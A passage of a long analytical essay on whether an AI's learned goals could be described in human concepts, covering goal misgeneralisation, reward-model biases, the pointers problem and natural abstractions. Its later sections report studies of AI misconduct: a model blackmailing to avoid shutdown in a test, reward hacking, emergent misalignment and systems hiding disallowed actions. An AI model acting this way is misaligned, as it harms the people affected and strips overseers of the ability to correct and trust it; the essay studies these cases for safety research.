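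If they are right, scheming becomes less likely, but goals may become harder to read. A network full of habits might steer towards something that has no short description, even if each habit is easy to understand.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the problem with assuming equal chances. If you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle), the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you pick the chord. It is 1/3 if you pick the endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick the midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if you pick the midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Neither "a random chord" nor "a random goal" has a definite meaning until someone specifies how it is picked.

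A commenter on the post answered that friendly goals are a tiny share of the possibilities on almost any measure, unless someone builds them in. The author replied that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would make an animal as clever as a mouse would also give it legs, yet it isn't hard to create a selection process that keeps producing legs. The reply seems right, and it applies to legibility too, so researchers have to look at what training produces to find out whether AIs end up with goals that people can't describe.

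### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known experiment, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent started at the left of each level, dodged enemies and obstacles, and was rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

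The agent still picked up the coin quite often, because the coin was in its way. In a repeat of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

"Go right" and "go to the wall" both fit this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made a version of the game in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the system also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the agent's learning, and its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the same reward, and someone who read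 only the critic would have been wrong about where the agent was going.

The same researchers found similar failures in other games:

| In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
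| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last game, the agent sometimes tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it already had.

A little variety in training largely fixed the CoinRun problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those few extra levels. The agent learned the simple rule, as we would expect if training favours short rules.

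Training may fail to remove a wrong goal if the levels that expose it are too rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the standard aim of maximising the average score with that of minimising the worst regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.1% of its average score, and training that is only approximately optimal for that average may never remove the fault. But the agent loses the whole reward on the unusual level, so its worst regret is large even though such levels are rare.

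The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately achieves the standard aim, but not when it approximately achieves the alternative. In simple grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the ideal behaviour. They also need a way to generate the unusual levels, so they can't correct for a difference that doesn't appear in any available level.

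Despite this later work, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

### A wrong goal that people can describe

"Go right" is the wrong goal, but it is a plain human concept, so anyone who found it in the agent could understand it at once. Other wrong goals might be mixtures of human concepts. For example, an AI could steer towards answers that are partly helpful, partly long and partly flattering, and people could describe that goal by listing the concepts and their weights. A goal might also have no human counterpart, so that no reasonably short list of human concepts would describe it accurately, and only this kind of goal supports premise 5.

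Every goal the agents learned in Langosco and colleagues' experiments fits a plain human concept: right, the corner, yellow things, or keys. People wouldn't count the pictures of keys as keys, but "things that look like keys" covers them.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more recent case. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. One reward signal was meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Although the reward applied only with that personality, the habit spread to answers given without it.

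"Mention goblins" is a very easy concept to understand, and it matched what the reward favoured, but people still had to find it. OpenAI first noticed the habit in November and had not found the cause when it began training GPT-5.5, which then had the habit too.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to end up with "weird" goals. A page of their supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, describes even today's AIs as steering in "alien directions" that mostly coincide with helpfulness. But the goals in their examples are mixtures of ordinary concepts, which a person could write down. In an example on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, an AI that has learned to paint a barn red might have come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely a whole collection of such things.

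These examples don't show that goals with no human counterpart are rare. Researchers set up the experiments so that one particular proxy would fit the training, then checked whether the agent followed it. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain the same behaviour, and say that finding one plausible proxy was enough for their purposes. OpenAI found the goblins because employees and users noticed the word. People would be much less likely to notice a model's outputs drifting towards something nobody had a word for, and would have trouble reporting it if they did.

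### What reward models respond to

Reward models give researchers a more direct way to look. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a score *r*. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score well. In the usual method, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

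If a reward model scores answer A 2 points above answer B, it predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The human comparisons used to train it constrain its scores for answers like the ones people compared, but not for very different text. A reward model shows what a network learns when people try to teach it what they value, although it isn't an agent with a goal.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten leading reward models scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on the model. One model's highest-scoring answers included "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "joy", and its lowest-scoring were mostly slurs and words for violence. People would recognise most of these as good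 and bad things.

The scores also reflected factors that nobody intended. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and several models gave low scores to the names of groups such as Black people, perhaps as a side effect of training against harmful answers. In a search for the highest-scoring three-token answers, one model gave 9.4 to "LIFE." with a pair of asterisks, about twice its score for the highest-scoring single word. Many of the highest-scoring longer answers weren't grammatical.

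The reward models also disagreed with each other. When Christian and colleagues had them rank several thousand things and concepts, five of the ten put "unconditional love" first, but one put "sports bra" first. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.55 with each other and 0.29 with rankings by internet users. The second figure is hard to interpret because the users were not a representative sample and could see pictures. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that some of the differences come from the language model that developers start with, and remain even when the preference data are the same. This is direct evidence for underdetermination, since different networks trained on the same preference data ended up with different values.

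Most of the known faults are mixtures of human concepts. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), reward models can favour length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user over correctness or helpfulness. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a test on which many reward models did little better than chance when style no longer indicated which answer was better. Style seems to have been a large part of the mixture for those models.

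Again, the methods tend to find faults that people can name. According to *RewardExplainer* (2026), one line of work measures a model's sensitivity to a list of known biases, while another has language models propose new ones, which they can only do in words. Sparse autoencoders can find features without a list, but researchers who use them to explain a model tend to focus on the features they can interpret.

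The best candidate for a target with no human counterpart comes from *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which reports that leading reward models score some meaningless text above good answers. Random text scores low, so the models are responding to something specific in the high-scoring gibberish, not rewarding anything unfamiliar. A person reading that gibberish sees nothing of value in it.

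This does not yet show that premise 5 is true of an AI's goals. Researchers may yet find a simple description of what the high-scoring text has in common. A language model also learns only from the reward model's scores for answers it tries, and developers usually penalise it for moving far from its starting behaviour, so it may never produce anything like the gibberish. It could instead learn to steer towards something much closer to the ordinary mixture of helpfulness, length and confidence.

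But the result shows that a translation of a reward model into human concepts can fail under strong optimisation, as the concept of an apple did in image classifiers. The description "helpful, long and confident" might accurately predict a reward model's scores for nearly every answer that people write, yet be completely wrong about the text that scores highest.

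## Whether goals are built from the concepts of the world model

The strongest reply to premise 5 starts from a difference between reward models and agents that plan. A reward model only has to score the text in front of it, while an agent that plans has to evaluate situations that haven't happened yet, using descriptions that come only from its world model. Suppose a heating controller chooses between opening the window and switching on the boiler by predicting the results. Its predictions describe a colder room, a warmer room or a higher fuel bill, so whatever ranks them has to take those descriptions as input. The goal is then built from the world model's concepts, and people who can read those concepts should be able to read the goal too.

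In symbols, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected score

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(\Lambda)\mid a\,\right]$$

where Λ stands for the latent variables in its world model and *U* is the goal. If Λ is legible, so are all the ingredients of *U*.

This applies only to agents that rank predicted outcomes. An agent made of habits, like the one Belrose and Pope imagine, may never do so. Even a planner could combine readable concepts in a way that is too complicated to understand, which is roughly what Ruthenis expects when he calls the inner workings of goals ad hoc. The reply therefore also needs a reason to expect *U* to be simple.

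### Caring about things that nobody observes

Human values have the same form, according to Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Suppose an AI tries to learn what someone wants by having them rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little news coverage. The pictures don't reveal it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. Occasionally a picture does show a mass grave, probably from a news broadcast, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

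The person cares about the killing, which is a latent variable, and the pictures are only evidence of it. People also care whether strangers they will never meet are happy, and whether someone who went missing ten years ago is alive and well. Their behaviour can't reveal all of this, because they act on their estimates of latent variables, which may be wrong, and they have no reason to act on things they can't affect.

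A latent variable belongs to a particular model, however, and may have no counterpart outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just seem happy. An AI that wants to help could adopt the person's world model, but it would then predict badly, and its own model contains no ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, the latent variables in one model correspond to in the world or in another model. In 2020 Wentworth considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He thought some cases were easy, since even an alien with a very different world model would notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

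In a follow-up with the same main title, Demski (2021) gives a harder case. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden cause, but many psychologists think it is a set of conditions that reinforce one another. An AI could model all of those links without having any variable for depression itself. If people asked it to reduce depression, it might settle for convincing them that depression had been cured. Demski suggests that people should want the AI's estimate of depression to follow the truth, as they conceive of it, rather than their own estimate. People already trust a good psychiatrist to judge depression better than they can, without sharing the psychiatrist's model of it.

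Someone trying to read an AI's goal faces the pointers problem in reverse. The goal is about latent variables in the AI's model, and people have to find out what those variables correspond to in their own models. If the AI's concept is a natural latent, and people make the same predictions as the AI about the observations the concept links, the translation theorem guarantees that a human model contains the information needed to define the concept. Otherwise there is no such guarantee. Under the reply to premise 5, then, how easily people can read an AI's goals depends on how easily they can read its concepts, so the reply can't be stronger than premises 2 and 3.

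### Alignment by default

Earlier in 2020, in *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth described how ordinary training might give an AI a good goal without anyone first solving the pointers problem. The argument goes:

1. A system that predicts the world well has to predict people, and what people do depends on what they value. Information about human values is therefore somewhere in its model.
2. That is little use by itself. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees, but you would still have to work out which molecules make up a tree. A molecular simulation of people contains their values in the same inconvenient form.
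3. Real networks can't keep track of every molecule, so they rely on compact summaries. Many networks that learned only to predict represent "tree" very simply, as the activity of one neuron or as one direction in the activity of several.
4. The same should be true of what people value. Evolution left humans with a jumble of values, but a tree's biology is a jumble too, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction.
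5. Developers then train the system on people's ratings. These never match people's values exactly. The system could earn good ratings by learning how the raters behave, mistakes included, or by reusing the representation of human values it already has. If reuse is easier, training may settle on that.

In Wentworth's account, the system then uses its own concept of human values as a proxy for the ratings, which the developers had used as a proxy for those values. A commenter on the post illustrated why a few examples might be enough to convey a concept. If someone who doesn't speak your language points at one power outlet and then at another, you assume they mean power outlets. You don't consider "places to avoid touching with a screwdriver", though it fits equally well.

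Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values and, if they did, a 10 to 20% chance that later training would use it. He put the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, when the first aligned systems would have to help align their successors. He thought the most likely failure was deception. This needn't be intentional, because developers who keep the systems that seem to behave well are selecting for the appearance of good behavior.

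He later said that nearly everyone he had talked to about the post had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. He is confident that the inputs, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, and has since raised his probability for the claim he meant from 70% to at least 85%. He is much less confident about the values themselves, because cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree. Readers had reason to miss the distinction, since the post says that predictive systems will probably represent "human values" in a simple way.

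The distinction weakens step 5 as a route to alignment, since there may be no existing representation of human values to reuse. But the reply to premise 5 requires only representations of the goal's inputs. An AI that cares about trees, cars and people in some strange proportion has the wrong goal, but people could still write that goal down.

### How much the ratings may reveal

Step 5 also requires ratings that are good enough for the system to find that human values explain them, but too poor for it to learn how the raters go wrong. Wentworth says it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

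A calculation with invented numbers shows what the window depends on. Suppose the system has a million concepts and "what people value" is one of them. Singling it out takes about 20 bits of evidence, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Any other concept disagrees with it about half the time. The raters follow their values except in the 2% of cases where a confident tone fools them, and describing how it fools them takes 200 extra bits. Raters also slip at random and give the opposite rating with probability ε. Whenever two explanations disagree about a case, the rating favours the correct one by an average of

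$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ \text{bits}$$

| Random slips | Ratings needed to single out human values | Ratings after which modelling the raters fits better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 16 | about 3,900 |
| 30% | about 80 | about 20,000 |

The system does best by using human values when the number of ratings falls between the two figures in a row. Noisier ratings raise both figures by the same factor, so they help only developers who would otherwise collect too many ratings. The 200-bit figure matters more. If the system already has a concept of what a rater would approve of, using it takes no more bits than using human values, and a few cases in which the raters were fooled would be enough to favour it. A language model that has read millions of reviews, exam reports and arguments about taste probably has such a concept.

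That makes alignment by default less likely, but the goal would be about as readable on either side of the window, because "what a rater would approve of" is an ordinary human concept.

### The length of a goal

The same counting gives a reason to expect goals to be simple, at least when written in the world model's terms. Suppose an agent's goal is a weighted mixture of five of its million concepts. Naming five concepts takes

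$$5\log_2 10^6 \approx 100\ \text{bits}$$

and a weight for each, at 8 bits apiece, brings the total to about 140. A goal that gives a separate 8-bit weight to each of 4,096 raw activations (the numbers inside one layer) takes 32,768 bits, more than 200 times as many. If every extra bit halves a goal's chance of being learned, as the earlier calculation about the 24 untested situations assumed, the longer goal has practically no chance unless it earns more reward.

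Defining the million concepts would take far more than 140 bits, but the system has already learned them in order to predict. Wentworth makes this point in the comments on *Alignment By Default*. Human values needn't be simple in themselves, as long as they add little complexity to a system that already has many natural abstractions.

But a goal that takes more bits to describe need not take more weights to store. A component that reads 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights whether they pick out one concept or a direction that means nothing to anyone. Counting bits therefore favours short goals only if training is biased towards goals that are short in the network's own concepts. Networks do generalise as if they had some bias towards simple rules, but the high-scoring gibberish suggests that reward models respond to more than a few tidy concepts.

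A goal that can be stated briefly in the AI's concepts is legible to humans only if they share those concepts. If a goal uses five concepts, and each independently has a 90% chance of having a good human translation, there is a 59% chance that all five do. At 50% each, the chance falls to 3%. Goals tend to be less legible than the concepts they contain, because one untranslated concept can spoil the whole description.

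A short goal is not necessarily the right one either. There are about 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> ways to choose five concepts from a million. Nearly all of these combinations are goals that no person would want, though people could understand any of them once they had translated the concepts.

### Two players with the same concepts

Two chess players can look at a board and see exactly the same things, such as who has more material, whose king is exposed and which pawns are weak. One wants White to win and the other wants Black to win. Their world models are identical and their goals are opposites:

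$$U_{\text{Black}} = -\,U_{\text{White}}$$

A tool that only looked for concepts would produce the same list for both players. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how each player uses the concepts. For example, they could strengthen the representation of "White's king is exposed" and see whether the player starts defending the king or attacking it.

An AI might accurately represent that people dislike lies and use that knowledge only to avoid getting caught lying. Finding a concept of what people dislike inside a system is therefore no evidence that the system dislikes the same things.

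Behaviour alone doesn't always determine the sign either. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that an observer can easily infer precisely the wrong values from behaviour, even when considering only simple explanations. A player who wants to win and always picks the best move for winning makes the same moves as a player who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing. People dismiss the second explanation because of what they already assume about other people, but they would have to justify that assumption for an AI.

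The chess players are a fairly hopeful case, because someone who understood all their concepts would need only one more bit of information to know which side each was on. Premise 5 describes a much worse case, in which no list of human concepts would be enough to describe the AI's goals, whatever signs and weights the concepts were given.

### Preferences in language models

Language models provide a partial test, because they learn many concepts from human text before developers train them to behave in particular ways. If their goals are built from these concepts, models from different developers should have somewhat similar preferences, and training a model on one kind of case should also affect its behavior in other cases that fall under the same human concept.

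*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, reports what models preferred when asked to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models had firmer preferences, which changed less when the question was reworded. They were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would form such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. A utility function, which gives each outcome a score, predicted larger models' choices more accurately. The preferences of more capable models were also more alike.

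The consistency is weak evidence that the preferences are built from the world model's concepts. If someone shuffled a list of outcomes once and always chose whichever came higher, their choices would contain no cycles and a utility function would fit them perfectly. The growing similarity between models is better evidence, because arbitrary rankings wouldn't agree, but it may come from the human text that all the models learned from. The outcomes were also described in words, so the method could hardly detect a preference that words can't describe. A model's stated preferences may also differ from the outcomes it acts to bring about.

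Models with similar preferences can still have different priorities. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers gave models more than 300,000 queries in which values conflicted, and found that each developer's models had distinct priorities. The models could all have had the same concepts of honesty and kindness but weighted them differently, which would be consistent with the reply to premise 5.

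### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

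The model could have fitted the training data by learning only to write insecure code. The wider change suggests that training strengthened something more general that the model already represented, such as malice. A control experiment supports this. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model learned to write much the same code but didn't become misaligned elsewhere. What the code meant in human terms seems to have made the difference. However, most of the model's answers were still normal, so training hadn't completely replaced its goals with malice.

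OpenAI researchers studied a model that sometimes gave misaligned answers. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and picked out the 100 internal features whose estimated contributions differed most between the two. To interpret each feature, they looked for the words it most resembled, which included "fraudulent", "hypocrisy", "hacker" and "immoral". Every feature has a nearest word, even if no human concept fits it, so a single label would prove little. But many of the labels concern wrongdoing, which is harder to explain unless the features do too.

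A similar effect occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for what it does. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, models picked up various kinds of misbehaviour exactly when they began to reward hack, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Telling the models during training that the hacks were acceptable greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, though the models kept hacking. As with the insecure code, the effect of the same actions depended on whether the model had reason to see them as wrong.

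### Teaching reasons

Developers want good behaviour to spread in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, an AI learns that the company plans to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude, playing the AI, sometimes resorted to blackmail. Nearly all of its training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary chats, and it behaved worse when it could use software tools.

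The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. Misbehaviour, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. In those conversations the AI had no tools and faced no temptation itself.

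Training on the advice data also improved the model's score on a broader automated audit more than training on imitations of the test did. The last step in preparing the data was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Together they cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Advice to a user, or a story about a difficult conversation, probably couldn't have this effect unless training changed something general that these cases share.

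What the models learned may be a character more than a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct may have been partly tied to the role of Claude. After learning the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. A character is still a human concept, but knowing which character a model is playing is useful only if the model keeps playing it. Kutasov and colleagues mostly measured behaviour, and say they can't fully explain why their methods work.

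Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that goals depend on the world model. They trained models on documents discussing a "Model Spec", a statement of how a model should behave, and then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if the earlier documents had described different specs. This fits the idea that training builds goals from what a model has already learned. It also clearly shows that alignment training can leave a model's goals underdetermined.

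Anthropic's later experience has been less encouraging. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training reliably attached goals to general human concepts, developers wouldn't need such carefully prepared data to make good conduct carry over from chats to tool use.

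The two findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found both broad and narrow effects, depending on the data. Narrow effects also count against the reply to premise 5 less than they might seem to, because a bad rule such as "Be ethical in chats, but not when using tools" is still easy to understand. But if a model's conduct depends on hundreds of such conditions, the full description gets long and eventually resembles the arbitrary lists of exceptions that made up most of the 16.8 million rules.

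### Agents shaped mostly by reinforcement

All of these experiments began with models that had learned to predict human text. Such a model has concepts like fraud, kindness and malice before it receives any reward, and later training can use them. An agent that learns mostly from rewards starts without these concepts and has to learn them at the same time as its goal.

If an agent that learns from rewards alone makes plans, its goal has to apply to the outcomes its world model predicts, but the concepts in that model needn't be ones that humans use. The agents in CoinRun and similar games learned this way, and their goals were easy to describe, but the games contained little besides walls, coins, keys and cheese. These agents are weak evidence about agents in a world where millions of concepts are available.

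Today's most capable systems lie in between, because they learn first from text and then from a great deal of reinforcement learning. The evidence on whether what they learn first survives the later training is mildly encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues took several versions of a small Claude model, some of which had learned the constitution from documents, and trained them all with reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour. The versions that had learned the constitution kept their advantage. But the rewards in that experiment encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the constitution. The researchers don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it.

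In November 2025, Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but that he was still very worried about future ones. Since then, according to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. It is easy to describe what these systems did but harder to establish what they were trying to achieve, and Lindsey expects a model's written reasoning to become less useful as evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

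More reinforcement learning could also change an AI's concepts. A text predictor benefits from representing anything people write about, whether or not it matters to a later goal. An agent that learns mainly from rewards benefits most from the distinctions that affect its rewards. In the grid game, for example, one system needed "top half" and the other needed "rim". The agent's goal would then help determine which concepts it has, so reading its concepts first would no longer be independent of knowing its goal.

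## Concepts that depend on the mind that uses them

The grid game suggests that an agent's goal can affect which concepts it forms. The rest of the agent's makeup can affect them too, a possibility Yudkowsky raised in June 2024 in a reply to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. Wentworth had guessed that they differ mainly over the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he thought Yudkowsky basically rejects. He gave Yudkowsky's side a 10 to 20% chance of being right. If it is right, he would expect nearly every technical plan for aligning AI to fail.

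### Yudkowsky's ranking

Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. It ranks concepts by how well he expects an AI's version to match ours:

1. Concepts that only predict the natural world should match best. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI.
2. Concepts about possible actions, and about what things can be used for, should match less well.
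3. Reflective concepts, which mix facts about the world with facts about the AI's own workings, should match worst.

Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead rate problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, or only divide them into those it can predict and those it can't. Yudkowsky isn't certain about this example, and says the idea may be general enough that an AI would have a matching concept. But he calls both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) "heavily reflective".

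In item 33 of his 2022 list on MIRI's website, he calls AI utterly alien and makes no such distinctions. He writes that very likely nothing inside GPT-3 would translate well into human thinking, even if people could see what its numbers represent. A recognisable concept of an electron would be a counterexample to that claim, but not to the 2024 ranking. The practical difference between the two positions is smaller than it looks, because the concepts he still expects to be alien include the ones developers would most need to describe a safe AI.

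One commenter thought existing evidence refuted Yudkowsky. Anthropic and OpenAI had used sparse autoencoders to extract features from their language models, and many of the features looked like ordinary human concepts. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was related to Alcatraz, San Francisco and tourist destinations. The OpenAI study's first author replied that people overrate how explainable such features are. His team had found a neuron in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to the word "stop", but it didn't respond to most uses of the word and turned out to respond to "don't stop" and "won't stop". The 2024 ranking also predicts that an AI could have a perfectly clean feature for something outside itself, such as a bridge, so a test of the ranking would have to look at reflective concepts.

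### A definition and six cases

Yudkowsky suggests looking for a step in a concept's definition where the boundary depends on your mind instead of on facts about the environment. He thinks most people can't do this because they project the boundary onto the environment, so that a dull lecture, for example, seems dull in itself.

To make this exact, write a concept as a rule *c*(*w*, *m*). Here *w* is the thing being judged, along with the rest of the world, and *m* is the makeup of whoever applies the rule, including its body and tools. The concept is mind-dependent if changing only the user can change the answer:

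$$c(w,m)\neq c(w,m')\quad\text{for some } w \text{ and some } m, m'$$

A concept depends on the mind that uses it only if the same rule gives different results for different users. If using different rules were enough, nearly every concept would qualify, because people draw boundaries in different places. For example, after a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may hold that a couple were never married, while a registrar holds that they were. The priest and the registrar are using different rules, and neither rule refers to the person applying it.

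| Concept | What the rule refers to | Mind-dependent? |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | Charge, mass and other physical properties | No |
| Apple | The fruit of a particular kind of tree | No |
| Marriage | Laws, ceremonies and what a community recognises | No |
| Money | What people in general accept as payment | No |
| Easy to understand | The effort it costs whoever is judging | Yes |
| "My own goals", as used in an AI's beliefs about itself | The goals of whoever is thinking it | Yes |

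Money wouldn't exist without minds, but it doesn't depend on the mind of any one user. Someone who loses all faith in banknotes can still spend them. An AI might need human data to learn the concept, but it wouldn't need a human mind. It could learn what money is by watching people trade, even if it had never wanted money itself.

The definition gives a yes or no, whereas Yudkowsky's ranking has degrees, which could reflect how much information about the user the rule requires. "Electron" requires none. "Within reach" requires little more than the length of an arm, and "easy to understand" may require most of what there is to know about how a mind learns. This would explain why concepts about actions come in the middle. As one commenter pointed out, an AI will have completely different sensors and means of acting from ours, but people can look those up more easily than they can work out what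 an AI finds difficult.

Mind-dependence also limits where the translation theorem applies, because the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the same observations. Suppose Alice's concept of difficulty explains why two chapters of a physics book both felt like hard work. The observations *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then her feelings of effort. If Bob is an AI with no such feelings, he doesn't have these observations, and the theorem doesn't apply.

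People still share reflective concepts. When a commenter asked whether two random humans should have the same problem with each other, another answered that human brains have much the same architecture, so the differences between them are usually small. If so, the problem is a matter of degree, and it remains unclear how different two minds can be before they fail to share these concepts.

### Human values as facts about the environment

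Most of these concepts stop being mind-dependent once someone specifies the user. "Easy to understand" depends on who is judging, but "easy for people to understand" specifies people as the judges, and people are part of an AI's environment. A commenter made this point about reflective concepts in general, adding that someone who met intelligent aliens could learn, without self-reflection, to predict what the aliens valued and found easy to understand.

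The main reply to Yudkowsky applies the same idea to human values. Like Wentworth's case for alignment by default, it starts from the premise that an AI needs to predict people. Predicting people as if they were pursuing goals takes little computation, so an efficient world model should contain human values as fairly explicit variables. The commenter who gave the reply also expects, less confidently, that an AI would represent the values people would reach if they thought for longer. When someone struggles to explain what they would like to care about, an AI can predict them better if it represents what they are trying to express, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps in guessing which wrong answers students will give.

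Another commenter objected that people's stated values often differ from the values their choices reveal. The reply was that an AI would need both, because people use their stated values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do.

Wentworth responded to Yudkowsky about a year and a half later. He thought it obvious that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally as people do. The concept of what is easy for a human might still be natural for any mind that has to predict humans, though he wasn't confident of that, and the AI would use it very differently. A person who finds a page difficult rereads it, while an AI that predicts the difficulty might add a diagram or exploit the reader's confusion. Wentworth also expects the first important uses of strong AI to be in science and engineering, which shouldn't need many reflective concepts, and he has come to doubt that corrigibility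 is a reflective concept. Yudkowsky describes corrigibility by having an AI imagine that it is prone to errors while building a second AI, and ask how it would want the second AI to behave. The behaviour may not be reflective even though this description of it is very reflective.

The main reply assumes that there is a definite fact about what people value, and that prediction would lead an AI to discover it. One commenter compared people to a thermostat. We can describe a thermostat as wanting its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at the right temperature. When it breaks, we can say that it has changed its mind or that it would want to be repaired. All these descriptions fit a working thermostat, so choosing between them is partly a matter of interpretation. A very capable AI might face the same choice when describing what we want. A commenter on *We don't know our own values, but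 reward bridges the is-ought* doubts that people's desires converge on any one thing that could be called "human values".

*Training human models is an unsolved problem* adds that developers want an AI to model people the way people model one another, which takes more than good predictions. For example, an AI could predict every cigarette a smoker has and every attempt to quit without determining whether the smoker really values smoking. Most people would say the smoker values quitting, but that conclusion depends on a judgment about which desires count, not only on the smoker's behavior.

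Observation also corrects an AI's concept of human approval only while there are people to observe. In the same discussion as Yudkowsky's reply, a commenter imagined an AI that models the world as quantum fields. It can predict whether the person in front of it will say yes or no. But once it acts where nobody is watching, there is no reaction to predict, so it has to judge whether a human would accept the action by using whatever stand-in for human approval it has learned. If natural abstraction fails, that stand-in may differ greatly from what people would say.

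These objections show that human values are less clearly defined than electrons or apples. But what people want, however vague, is still a fact about people, so it doesn't depend on the AI's mind.

### Knowing what people value and valuing it

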